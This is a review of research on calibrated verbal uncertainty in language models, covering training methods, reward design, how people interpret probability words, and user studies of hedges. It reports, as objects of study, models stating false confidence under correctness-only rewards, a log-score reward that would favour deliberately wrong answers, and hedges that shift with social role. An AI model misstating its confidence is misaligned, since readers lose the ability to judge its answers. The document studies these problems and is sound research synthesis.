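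The ten replies about the railway station would produce these training examples:

| Date given | Replies | Compatible with | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 6 | 5 of 9 others | likely |
| 1913 | 2 | 1 of 9 others | almost impossible |
| 1908 | 1 | none | impossible |
| 1921 | 1 | none | impossible |

All ten go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each date about as often as before, but with a suitable hedge. The training is meant to change only how the model words its answers, so no one has to supply the correct date.

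It also shows a problem with the phrases. If the station really opened in 1921, one of the examples teaches the model to call the true date impossible. Low agreement shows only that the model has little support for a date, whereas "impossible" means that the date is wrong. A person in the same position would say "this is only a guess". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model named Bryan Elsley and in the same sentence called it unlikely that he was the director. In more than half of its answers to PopQA, whose questions are often obscure, that model called its own claim "impossible" or "almost impossible". The faithfulness score counts these answers as successes because their decisiveness and the model's confidence are both low.

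FUT raised that score (cMFG) much more than asking for hedges did. On PopQA, three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, 0.55 to 0.59 when prompted to hedge, and 0.71 to 0.79 after FUT. After FUT, the largest also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. A version that predicted confidence as a number scored only slightly higher, so hedges don't seem much harder to learn than percentages. Using a different set of hedging phrases made little difference.

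The loss in accuracy depends on the comparison. The trained 13-billion-parameter model scored between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points lower on the three sets of questions than the same model with an ordinary prompt. But the untrained model was more accurate when asked to hedge, and the trained model scored 6.6 points below that on Natural Questions. The scoring accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so longer replies may have had an advantage. FUT also does not correct confident errors. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten learns to call that date certain.

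Fixed examples of this kind go out of date. The model needs examples to learn how to hedge, but the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows. Yona and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox. Suppose a developer prepares the station examples and then trains the model on railway archives, after which it gives 1921 every time. The old examples would now teach it to call a date impossible even though it gives that date consistently. Conversely, if a model no longer reliably recalls a fact, an old example that states the fact without a hedge teaches it false confidence.

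FUT reduces this risk by taking its examples from the model itself and keeping the model's answers much the same. Eikema and colleagues confirmed this similarity by comparing answers from before and after training. A developer would still need new examples after any later training that changed the model's knowledge. This would be practical for the models in the study, since generating the examples took 15 hours and training took about two and a half.

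### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers throughout training and the reward depends on those answers, so the target changes as the model does. The most direct approach is to reward the model by the test-scoring rule, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ).

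*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that work this way. TruthRL sets λ to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of λ. Each model therefore has one fixed level of caution, although a medical service and a pub quiz need different levels. The paper's own method allows fine control over the target. In its experiments, the trained models largely kept their general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with other methods.

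A model can also state a confidence q and let the user choose the threshold. This turns out to require almost the same reward. Imagine that the model answers whenever q is higher than t, and that the trainer multiplies the points by 2(1−t) so that no penalty becomes enormous. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \quad\text{for a right answer,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{for a wrong one}$$

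With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results fit a single formula:

$$2qc - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives this formula from the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues constructed the same reward by subtracting a Brier penalty from the score for correctness.

Under this reward, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, would give an average of 0.60 in both cases, so it would not discourage the model from claiming certainty.

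The choice of penalty matters because some penalties that favour accurate percentages also favour wrong answers. Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the same answer stated at 60% would then earn

$$0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07$$

on average. An obviously wrong year stated with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

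To test the Brier version, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

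| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets, as it would for a model that stated 100% every time. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its percentages were useless for finding errors. With the Brier penalty, the AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets, so the model learned more than its average accuracy. These values are slightly below the range that Yona and colleagues found for other confidence signals.

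The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and did not lower it on the unfamiliar ones. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy in that subject was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without the examples. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning from the examples made the model forget other things.

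Changing the reward improved calibration more than having the model write about its uncertainty. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. A model's written analysis of its uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the percentage after it is accurate.

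The trained model's percentages could still contradict each other. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in all the different answers should total no more than 100%. On unfamiliar questions the total was often higher, as it would be if the model answered 1912 with 70% confidence in one conversation and 1913 with 60% in another. The method also trains only the stated numbers, so a developer who wants hedges in words has to add another step.

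Other researchers have made the reward depend on how useful the answer is to a reader. In 2024, Band and colleagues trained models to include confidence statements in long answers with many claims. They first made training examples by summarising how far several of the model's answers agreed, then used reinforcement learning to favour answers that helped a reader judge related questions accurately. Also in 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rewarded a "speaker" model according to how much confidence a "listener" model inferred from its replies. Unlike rewards based on percentages, these rewards can penalise a hedge that readers would misunderstand. But if the reader is another model, training fits the assistant's wording to that model's interpretation, which may differ from people's.

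### Rewarding faithfulness

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RLMF, that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. The model first learns to attach an accurate confidence score to each sentence, and a second model then converts the scores into words.

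At the start of the first stage, the model learns the format from examples. It then writes a group of replies to each question, such as "It opened in 1912" with a confidence of 0.6, and software estimates its intrinsic confidence in each sentence from the agreement among sampled replies. The reward depends on faithfulness, whether the answer is correct, how well confidence matches correctness, and whether the format is right. Training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

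The new element is a self-judgment. The software calculates F_gold, the share of sentences in a reply whose stated confidence is close enough to the intrinsic confidence. The model has to predict this share, and its prediction is F_pred. The accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Suppose a reply has five sentences and four of the numbers are close enough, so F_gold is 0.8. If the model predicts 0.9, Z is 0.99, and if it predicts 0.2, Z is 0.64. When a reply is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, which is 1.99 for the first prediction and 1.64 for the second. Replies at or below the average for faithfulness get no boost, so a model can't make up for an unfaithful reply by correctly predicting that it is unfaithful.

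The model's own ratings also determine which questions it is trained on. Before training, it answers PopQA questions with hedges and rates how well each hedge matches its confidence. Liu and colleagues then train it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the reply, a choice of hedges for each number and details of the task or audience, and rewrites the reply to include suitable hedges. Keeping this stage separate helps to vary the wording, since reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases and the faithfulness score doesn't penalise this. It also lets a developer change the style for a new audience without repeating the expensive training.

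Liu and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models, as well as smaller ones, on ten sets of questions, including obscure facts, mathematics, questions about hallucinations and questions with no answer. They measured faithfulness with a revised cMFG, which depends less than the original on how a model's confidence is distributed. The table gives averages over the ten sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
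|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The paper's largest reported gain over standard reinforcement learning, 63%, came from Qwen3-8B. Without self-judgment, that model scored 0.75 on PopQA, its training task, but as low as 0.20 on another set. With self-judgment, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten sets. On Llama, the gain from self-judgment was about 9%. Both models also averaged 0.80 or 0.81 after training on mathematics problems, hallucination detection or unanswerable questions instead of PopQA.

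Accuracy did not fall in either model, and Llama's rose by ten points. The reward includes marks for correct answers, though, and Llama improved almost as much without self-judgment. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of questions. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen questions, its faithfulness was still 0.76 but its accuracy fell to 23%. A developer who copied the reward but not the method of selecting questions could end up with a model that described its confidence well and was usually wrong.

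Self-judgment made Llama's statements match its intrinsic confidence more closely, raising faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, but that confidence became a poorer guide to whether its answers were right, and its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. With a MetaFaith prompt, the large commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.61 and 0.70 for faithfulness, but they got 69% and 78% of the answers right. Someone who only wants the date of the station would do better with either of them than with the small models trained by RLMF.

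Human raters preferred the rewritten replies to those from FUT in 98% of comparisons for variety and for naturalness, 96% for suitability to the context and 95% for helpfulness. FUT's replies were easy to beat on style because they repeat the same few phrases and sentence patterns. Both sets of replies contained hedges, and the ratings don't show whether people drew the right conclusions from those hedges.

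### Adding doubt after the answer

A developer can also leave the model as it is and edit its replies. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, sample 20 answers to a question, group them by meaning and take one from the largest group. If 12 of the 20 say 1912, the raw confidence μ is 0.6. A rule fitted to earlier answers then corrects it:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

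The logit converts a probability into a number that can take any value, and σ converts it back. If earlier answers with 60% agreement were right less than 60% of the time, the rule lowers the stated probability. For example, with w = 0.5 and b = −0.4, 0.6 becomes about 0.45.

The software then searches a list of hedges for phrases that readers would associate with 45%. Each entry also shows how much readers disagree about the phrase, so the search can distinguish phrases with the same average meaning. Another model receives the five closest matches and rewrites the answer, perhaps as "It may have opened in 1912". Supplying these phrases worked better than giving the rewriting model the confidence distribution and letting it choose its own words.

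Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions, using the first 30% of each set to fit the rule. When confidence came from agreement among the 20 answers, the wording's calibration error fell by an average of 45% to 59%. A rule fitted to one set also reduced the error on the others, by 30% to 62%. Sometimes a rule from another set reduced the error more than the rule fitted to the set itself, because the models' overconfidence or underconfidence was easier to detect in the other set.

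The rewriting is supposed to change only the hedge, so accuracy should stay the same if the editor preserves the content. In an automatic check, the rewriting preserved content as well as the simpler rewriting method did. But like any remapping of scores, the correction can't improve discrimination. Producing 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation.

The study uses "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise someone who had read the answer. This measures the answer's correctness, not the model's intrinsic confidence. The study also uses three small language models in place of human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings, but real readers may interpret the phrases differently.

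### Whether the models learn more than a style

With this last method, the answering model never learns to hedge, so the doubt in its replies can't be an imitation. Training is riskier because the model could learn the shortcut that Yona and colleagues warn of, which is to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. A model that did this would score well on PopQA, where rare names and low confidence often go together.

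This shortcut can't explain all the results. RLMF worked on mathematics after training only on PopQA, and rare names don't indicate how difficult an equation is. With FUT, when asked who directed *Anything Else*, the trained model attached "very likely" to Woody Allen and "almost impossible" to a nonsensical alternative. Since the question was the same both times, the model must have used something about the answer to choose the hedge.

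The model could also be taking a subtler shortcut, judging how hard a question is for models in general, or how plausible an answer sounds, without using its own confidence. Earlier experiments with probes showed that difficulty alone predicts a great deal. Comparing hedges with agreement on ordinary test questions can't show which of these the model uses, because difficulty, plausibility and confidence tend to change together. A better test would teach the trained model the station's opening date and check whether it stopped hedging that date while still hedging the date of a similar station. If it still said "possibly 1921" when every sampled reply gave 1921, it would have learned to associate the hedge with the type of question.

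The experiments on FUT, the Brier penalty and RLMF all used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Kalai and two of his co-authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and Google researchers helped to develop RLMF, but neither paper reports using its proposals to train a released assistant. Developers may still use them without saying so, since companies seldom publish their full training methods.

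## What probability words mean to models and to people

A developer can train a model to write "likely" whenever its confidence is about 60%, but this helps only if readers also take the word to mean about 60%. People disagreed about what such words mean long before language models existed, and intelligence analysts and climate scientists have tried to standardize them.

### Intelligence estimates and climate reports

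In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned their government that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

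Kent and a colleague tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They started again with five levels of probability and gave each one a phrase.

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
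| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Sherman Kent's essay "Words of Estimative Probability" reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out combinations such as "serious possibility". In ordinary speech, "possible" can mean either that the odds are low or that the speaker has no idea of the odds. When a chatbot writes "possibly 1912", the reader can't tell which it means.

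Some colleagues objected that the scale gave language a false precision. Kent called them poets, but admitted that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. His attempt to put numbers on these judgements did not succeed. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" and some equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions.

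The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale on which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested whether the public understands these terms, using 25 samples of people from 24 countries who spoke 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the IPCC's reports and gave a best estimate of each probability, with a lower and an upper bound. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

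Readers who saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", understood the terms better than readers who had the IPCC's table of definitions to refer to, so supplying a glossary wasn't enough. With the range in the sentence, readings matched the official scale better, distinguished the terms more clearly and had narrower bounds. Readings in different languages also became more alike.

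The official scale was part of the problem. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an alternative scale based on what American participants said the terms meant in everyday use. About 40% of Australian and British interpretations fell within its ranges, still a minority but more than the 26% that fell within the official ones. Some of this gain is automatic, because the alternative ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much wider and a wider range includes more answers.

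Average readings of probability words hide how much people differ. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies into average human readings for 115 phrases, including 20% for "unlikely", 66% for "likely" and 85% for "very likely". But in one of those studies, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. "Possible" varies even more. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people used and understood it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. The combined averages also put "absolutely certain" (92%) below "certain" (96%), probably because the two figures come from different groups answering on different scales.

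### How models read the same words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tests how 19 models turn eleven probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models range from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated each expression ten times, without any surrounding sentence. The paper compares these ratings with average human readings that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies.

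On average, the models put the words in the same order as people, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word, and people's readings split between values near 0 and near 50.

Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give higher numbers than people. Human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96, so the models were about 5 points higher per word. The same calculation gives a difference of nearly 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and between 1 and 2 for "very likely" and "very unlikely". These differences are small compared with those between one person and another.

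The paper's abstract describes the upward bias as a feature of negative words such as "unlikely", but the detailed results show it for positive words too. The extra bias for negative words averaged only about 2 points, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. They warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may assume a lower risk than the model assigns to the word. Asking models to explain their answers usually made repeated answers more alike, but it didn't remove the bias. It also caused errors in some models. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

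The warning about side effects assumes that a model chooses words by the same rule it uses to read them. To test this, the researchers gave each model a random number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5's average error was 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 6.0, but four of the smaller models had average errors above 25.

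Some error is unavoidable when a model returns only a few different numbers. If it uses k evenly spaced values, each covers a stretch 100/k wide, and the average distance to the nearest value is a quarter of that:

$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so rounding could explain only about 1.7 of its 4.5 points. This test measures whether a model uses probability words consistently, so a model that used "unlikely" for 80% in both directions would pass.

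Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and others that models interpret the same probability expression as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less.

Duan and colleagues compared models with people in a different way. They told models to include phrases from their list when answering questions, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

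| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The right-hand column is a rough measure of how reliable GPT-4o's answers were when it used each phrase, not of how it understands the phrase. All eleven GPT-4o values that the paper compares with human readings are multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. This would happen if the researchers had rounded the scores and then stretched them to fill the scale. In that case, the 0 for "likely" would mean that it had the lowest score of the eleven, not that every answer containing it was wrong.

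"I think" accompanied more reliable answers than "very likely" did. On a set of school mathematics problems, human readings of GPT-4o's phrases separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. Using fitted values instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6. So a model can interpret "very likely" roughly as people do and still misuse it in its own answers, much as the earlier comparisons of hedges with intrinsic confidence suggested.

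### Choosing a word for a known probability

A model may also have to describe a probability from another source, such as a hospital's risk calculator. It then only has to choose suitable words, so it doesn't need to estimate its own confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task with 100 simulated predictions.

Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities, beginning for example 0.08, 0.06, 0.12, of the kind a forecasting program might produce over many runs. The researchers drew them from a Beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two numbers:

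$$\alpha = m(k-2)+1, \qquad \beta = (1-m)(k-2)+1$$

Here m is the most likely value, and k is a hypothetical sample size that controls how closely the values cluster around m. Combining ten values of m, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten values of k, from 50 to 950, gave the 100 combinations.

The models had to choose one of seven descriptors for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They chose another from a separate list of seven for the uncertainty of the prediction, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The predictions concerned floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. The researchers ran every case ten times at each of ten temperature settings.

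Consistency is the share of matching pairs among the ten repeated answers. If nine answers are "likely" and one is "very likely", 36 of the 45 pairs match, so the score is 0.8.

Calibration has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because it concerns only order. If a model calls a prediction of 45% "likely" and one of 65% "unlikely", it has put them in the wrong order. The software compares every pair of predictions with different descriptors and gives 1 for the right order, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong order. It then lowers the average if the model has used only g of the seven descriptors:

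$$\text{calibration} = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

J is the total for all the pairs, and J_max is the highest possible total. A model that used all seven descriptors in perfect order would score 1, even if each descriptor was a step too strong. A model that used only three descriptors could score at most 0.56.

| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
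|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

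GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, was far better than the others at describing likelihood. It used a different descriptor for each value of m and gave the same one every time. Changing the subject or the temperature made almost no difference. The subject did affect the smaller models' answers, but not in any regular way. For example, their answers didn't become steadily more cautious as the stakes rose. Higher temperatures made most of the smaller models less consistent but slightly better calibrated, because they used more of the descriptors. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since Qwen3-4B did better on likelihood than several larger models.

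Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with published probability ranges, including the IPCC's, because order alone can't show whether a descriptor has the right strength. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, and most of the others by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the likelihood, although GPT-5.4's net bias was only 0.01. The findings of Petridis and colleagues would predict the opposite, since a model that reads "unlikely" as a higher number than people do should choose words that understate the likelihood. The difference may come from the models or the standards of comparison. For now, readers have no good reason to adjust every model's words in the same direction.

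Every model scored poorly on uncertainty, keeping to moderate descriptors such as "somewhat certain" whatever the value of k. But the scoring exaggerates this failure, because the spread of the listed values depends on m as well as k. Their variance is roughly m(1 − m)/k, so at the same k, a prediction of 5% has about a fifth of the variance of one near 50%. A model that judged uncertainty by the spread would lose points for doing so. When the researchers scored the answers by variance instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B from 0.33 to 0.54.

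The predictions also covered only a small part of the descriptors' range. Even the most uncertain had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a model had little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain". The penalty for unused descriptors still counts leaving that term out as an error, though Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the caution may be appropriate.

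The researchers suspected that the models had trouble extracting the statistics from a list of 100 numbers, so they repeated the test with m and k stated in the prompt. Calibration and consistency did not improve for any model. Several small models did slightly worse, although their scores varied less between subjects. The researchers conclude that the models have difficulty turning known quantities into words. This is convincing for the small models' descriptions of likelihood, because a model that reads "0.65" has nothing left to calculate. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because a hypothetical sample size of 950 is an unfamiliar way to describe the spread of a prediction, and the models may not have understood what k meant.

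### Words, numbers or both

People interpret a word like "possible" in widely different ways, which is the first reason to use numbers instead. A percentage also conveys the size of a risk, which a confident statement in words can leave out. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, this caused alarm largely because the agency had not made clear that the category reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk.

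Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. In medicine and intelligence work, where misunderstandings can have serious consequences, speakers also tend to prefer numbers. A chatbot that copied ordinary speakers would therefore give probabilities in words, even though the people reading them tend to prefer numbers.

The argument for using words instead of numbers is that many probabilities are only rough, and a vague expression shows this. A figure such as 52% sounds exact, although people hear 50% as approximate. The wording around a number also affects how people respond to it. Ulmer and colleagues cite a finding that people trust "It is 60% certain" more than "I am 60% certain", but find the second more agreeable. If the 60% comes from repeated sampling, "I am 60% certain" is more accurate, because the figure describes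 how consistently the model gives the same answer.

The IPCC experiments support using both a word and a numerical range. Some readers prefer words, and the range limits how differently they interpret them. Its width also shows how rough the estimate is. Budescu recommends a standard range for each term, which writers could narrow when the evidence allows, for example from "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)". A model could also give a range when dating the railway station. Ten replies give a standard error of about 15 points, so "probably 1912 (45–75%)" would describe the model's consistency more accurately than "60%". The IPCC experiments tested how people understood experts' estimates, though, and adding a range to a bad estimate would make it easier to understand without making it more accurate.

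### What else a hedge conveys

Fixed definitions can't control everything that readers infer from a hedge. People often say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" as a polite way of saying "You misunderstood it", and listeners allow for this. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. They probably thought the speaker was softening bad news. People also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

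Chatbots learn from text written by people, who sometimes change how sure they sound to flatter a boss or protect their reputation. Ulmer and colleagues asked six models 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty either in one form (words or numbers) or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

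The questions were the same in every role, so their difficulty can't explain the change. The accuracy of the hedges changed too. In some roles, models used strong wording for right answers and weak wording for wrong ones, and in others they did the reverse. The models tested were small or mid-priced ones from around 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may be more consistent.

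The user's manner can have a similar effect. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that a user's uncertainty influences how much uncertainty the model expresses. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study of medical probabilities in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the condition was severe or the user sounded anxious. A tactful person might do the same, but a patient who wants to know the risk would learn less from the reply.

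A reader who interprets a model as they would a person may therefore dismiss real doubt as politeness, or mistake politeness for doubt. Developers could make both mistakes less likely by having the model hedge only when it is uncertain and show tact in other ways, such as by acknowledging that a diagnosis is frightening. Giving a reason for the doubt, as Ulmer and colleagues recommend, would also help, because "I'm not sure, because I found two different dates" is hard to mistake for politeness.

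Consistent wording should be easier to enforce in software than it was in Kent's office. He complained that nobody could tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was not allowed, whereas a program can check every reply against a fixed scale. But a reader told that deafness is "possible" may still think the word was chosen to be kind, so a number beside the word may be most useful when the news is bad.

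## What people do when a model says it is unsure

A reader can understand a hedge and still ignore it, or give it so much weight that they reject a correct answer. Researchers measure both trust, which is what people say they think of a system, including whether they would want to use it, and reliance, which is how often they go along with its answers. Neither measure shows whether people make better decisions, because someone who trusts a system less will reject some of its correct answers along with the wrong ones.

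### Hedges on medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could have answered from memory. Everyone could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot.

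One group saw these answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Willing to use it (1 to 5) |
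|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The effect on trust depended on what people were asked. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but all three groups gave it nearly the same rating, about 3.9 out of 5, for qualities such as competence and honesty.

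Because the hedges were random, they couldn't have taught people which answers to doubt. Participants in the first-person group answered 75.7% of questions correctly when they saw a hedge and 73.6% when they didn't, which is not a reliable difference. They seem instead to have become warier of the system as a whole. When it gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in this group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Such wariness helps when a system is wrong half the time, but with a more accurate system it would make people miss more correct answers.

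The wording also affected why people thought the system was unsure. Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system's limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% for impersonal hedges). Those who saw impersonal hedges more often thought the question was hard or the system had found conflicting information. A few people in these groups suspected the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the system seem human. Kim and colleagues note that someone who reads a hedge this way may not become more careful.

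### Doubting an answer without having a better one

Hedges that match a model's confidence can help readers judge its answers without improving their decisions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

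Readers given ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that readers could not get from the text. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

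The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. Readers' estimates rose with the confidence of the wording. They also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (a median of 115 words with GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

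Asking a model to sound unsure can also make it invent a reason for doubt. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they end up with the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knew little physics might have rejected the right answer for this reason.

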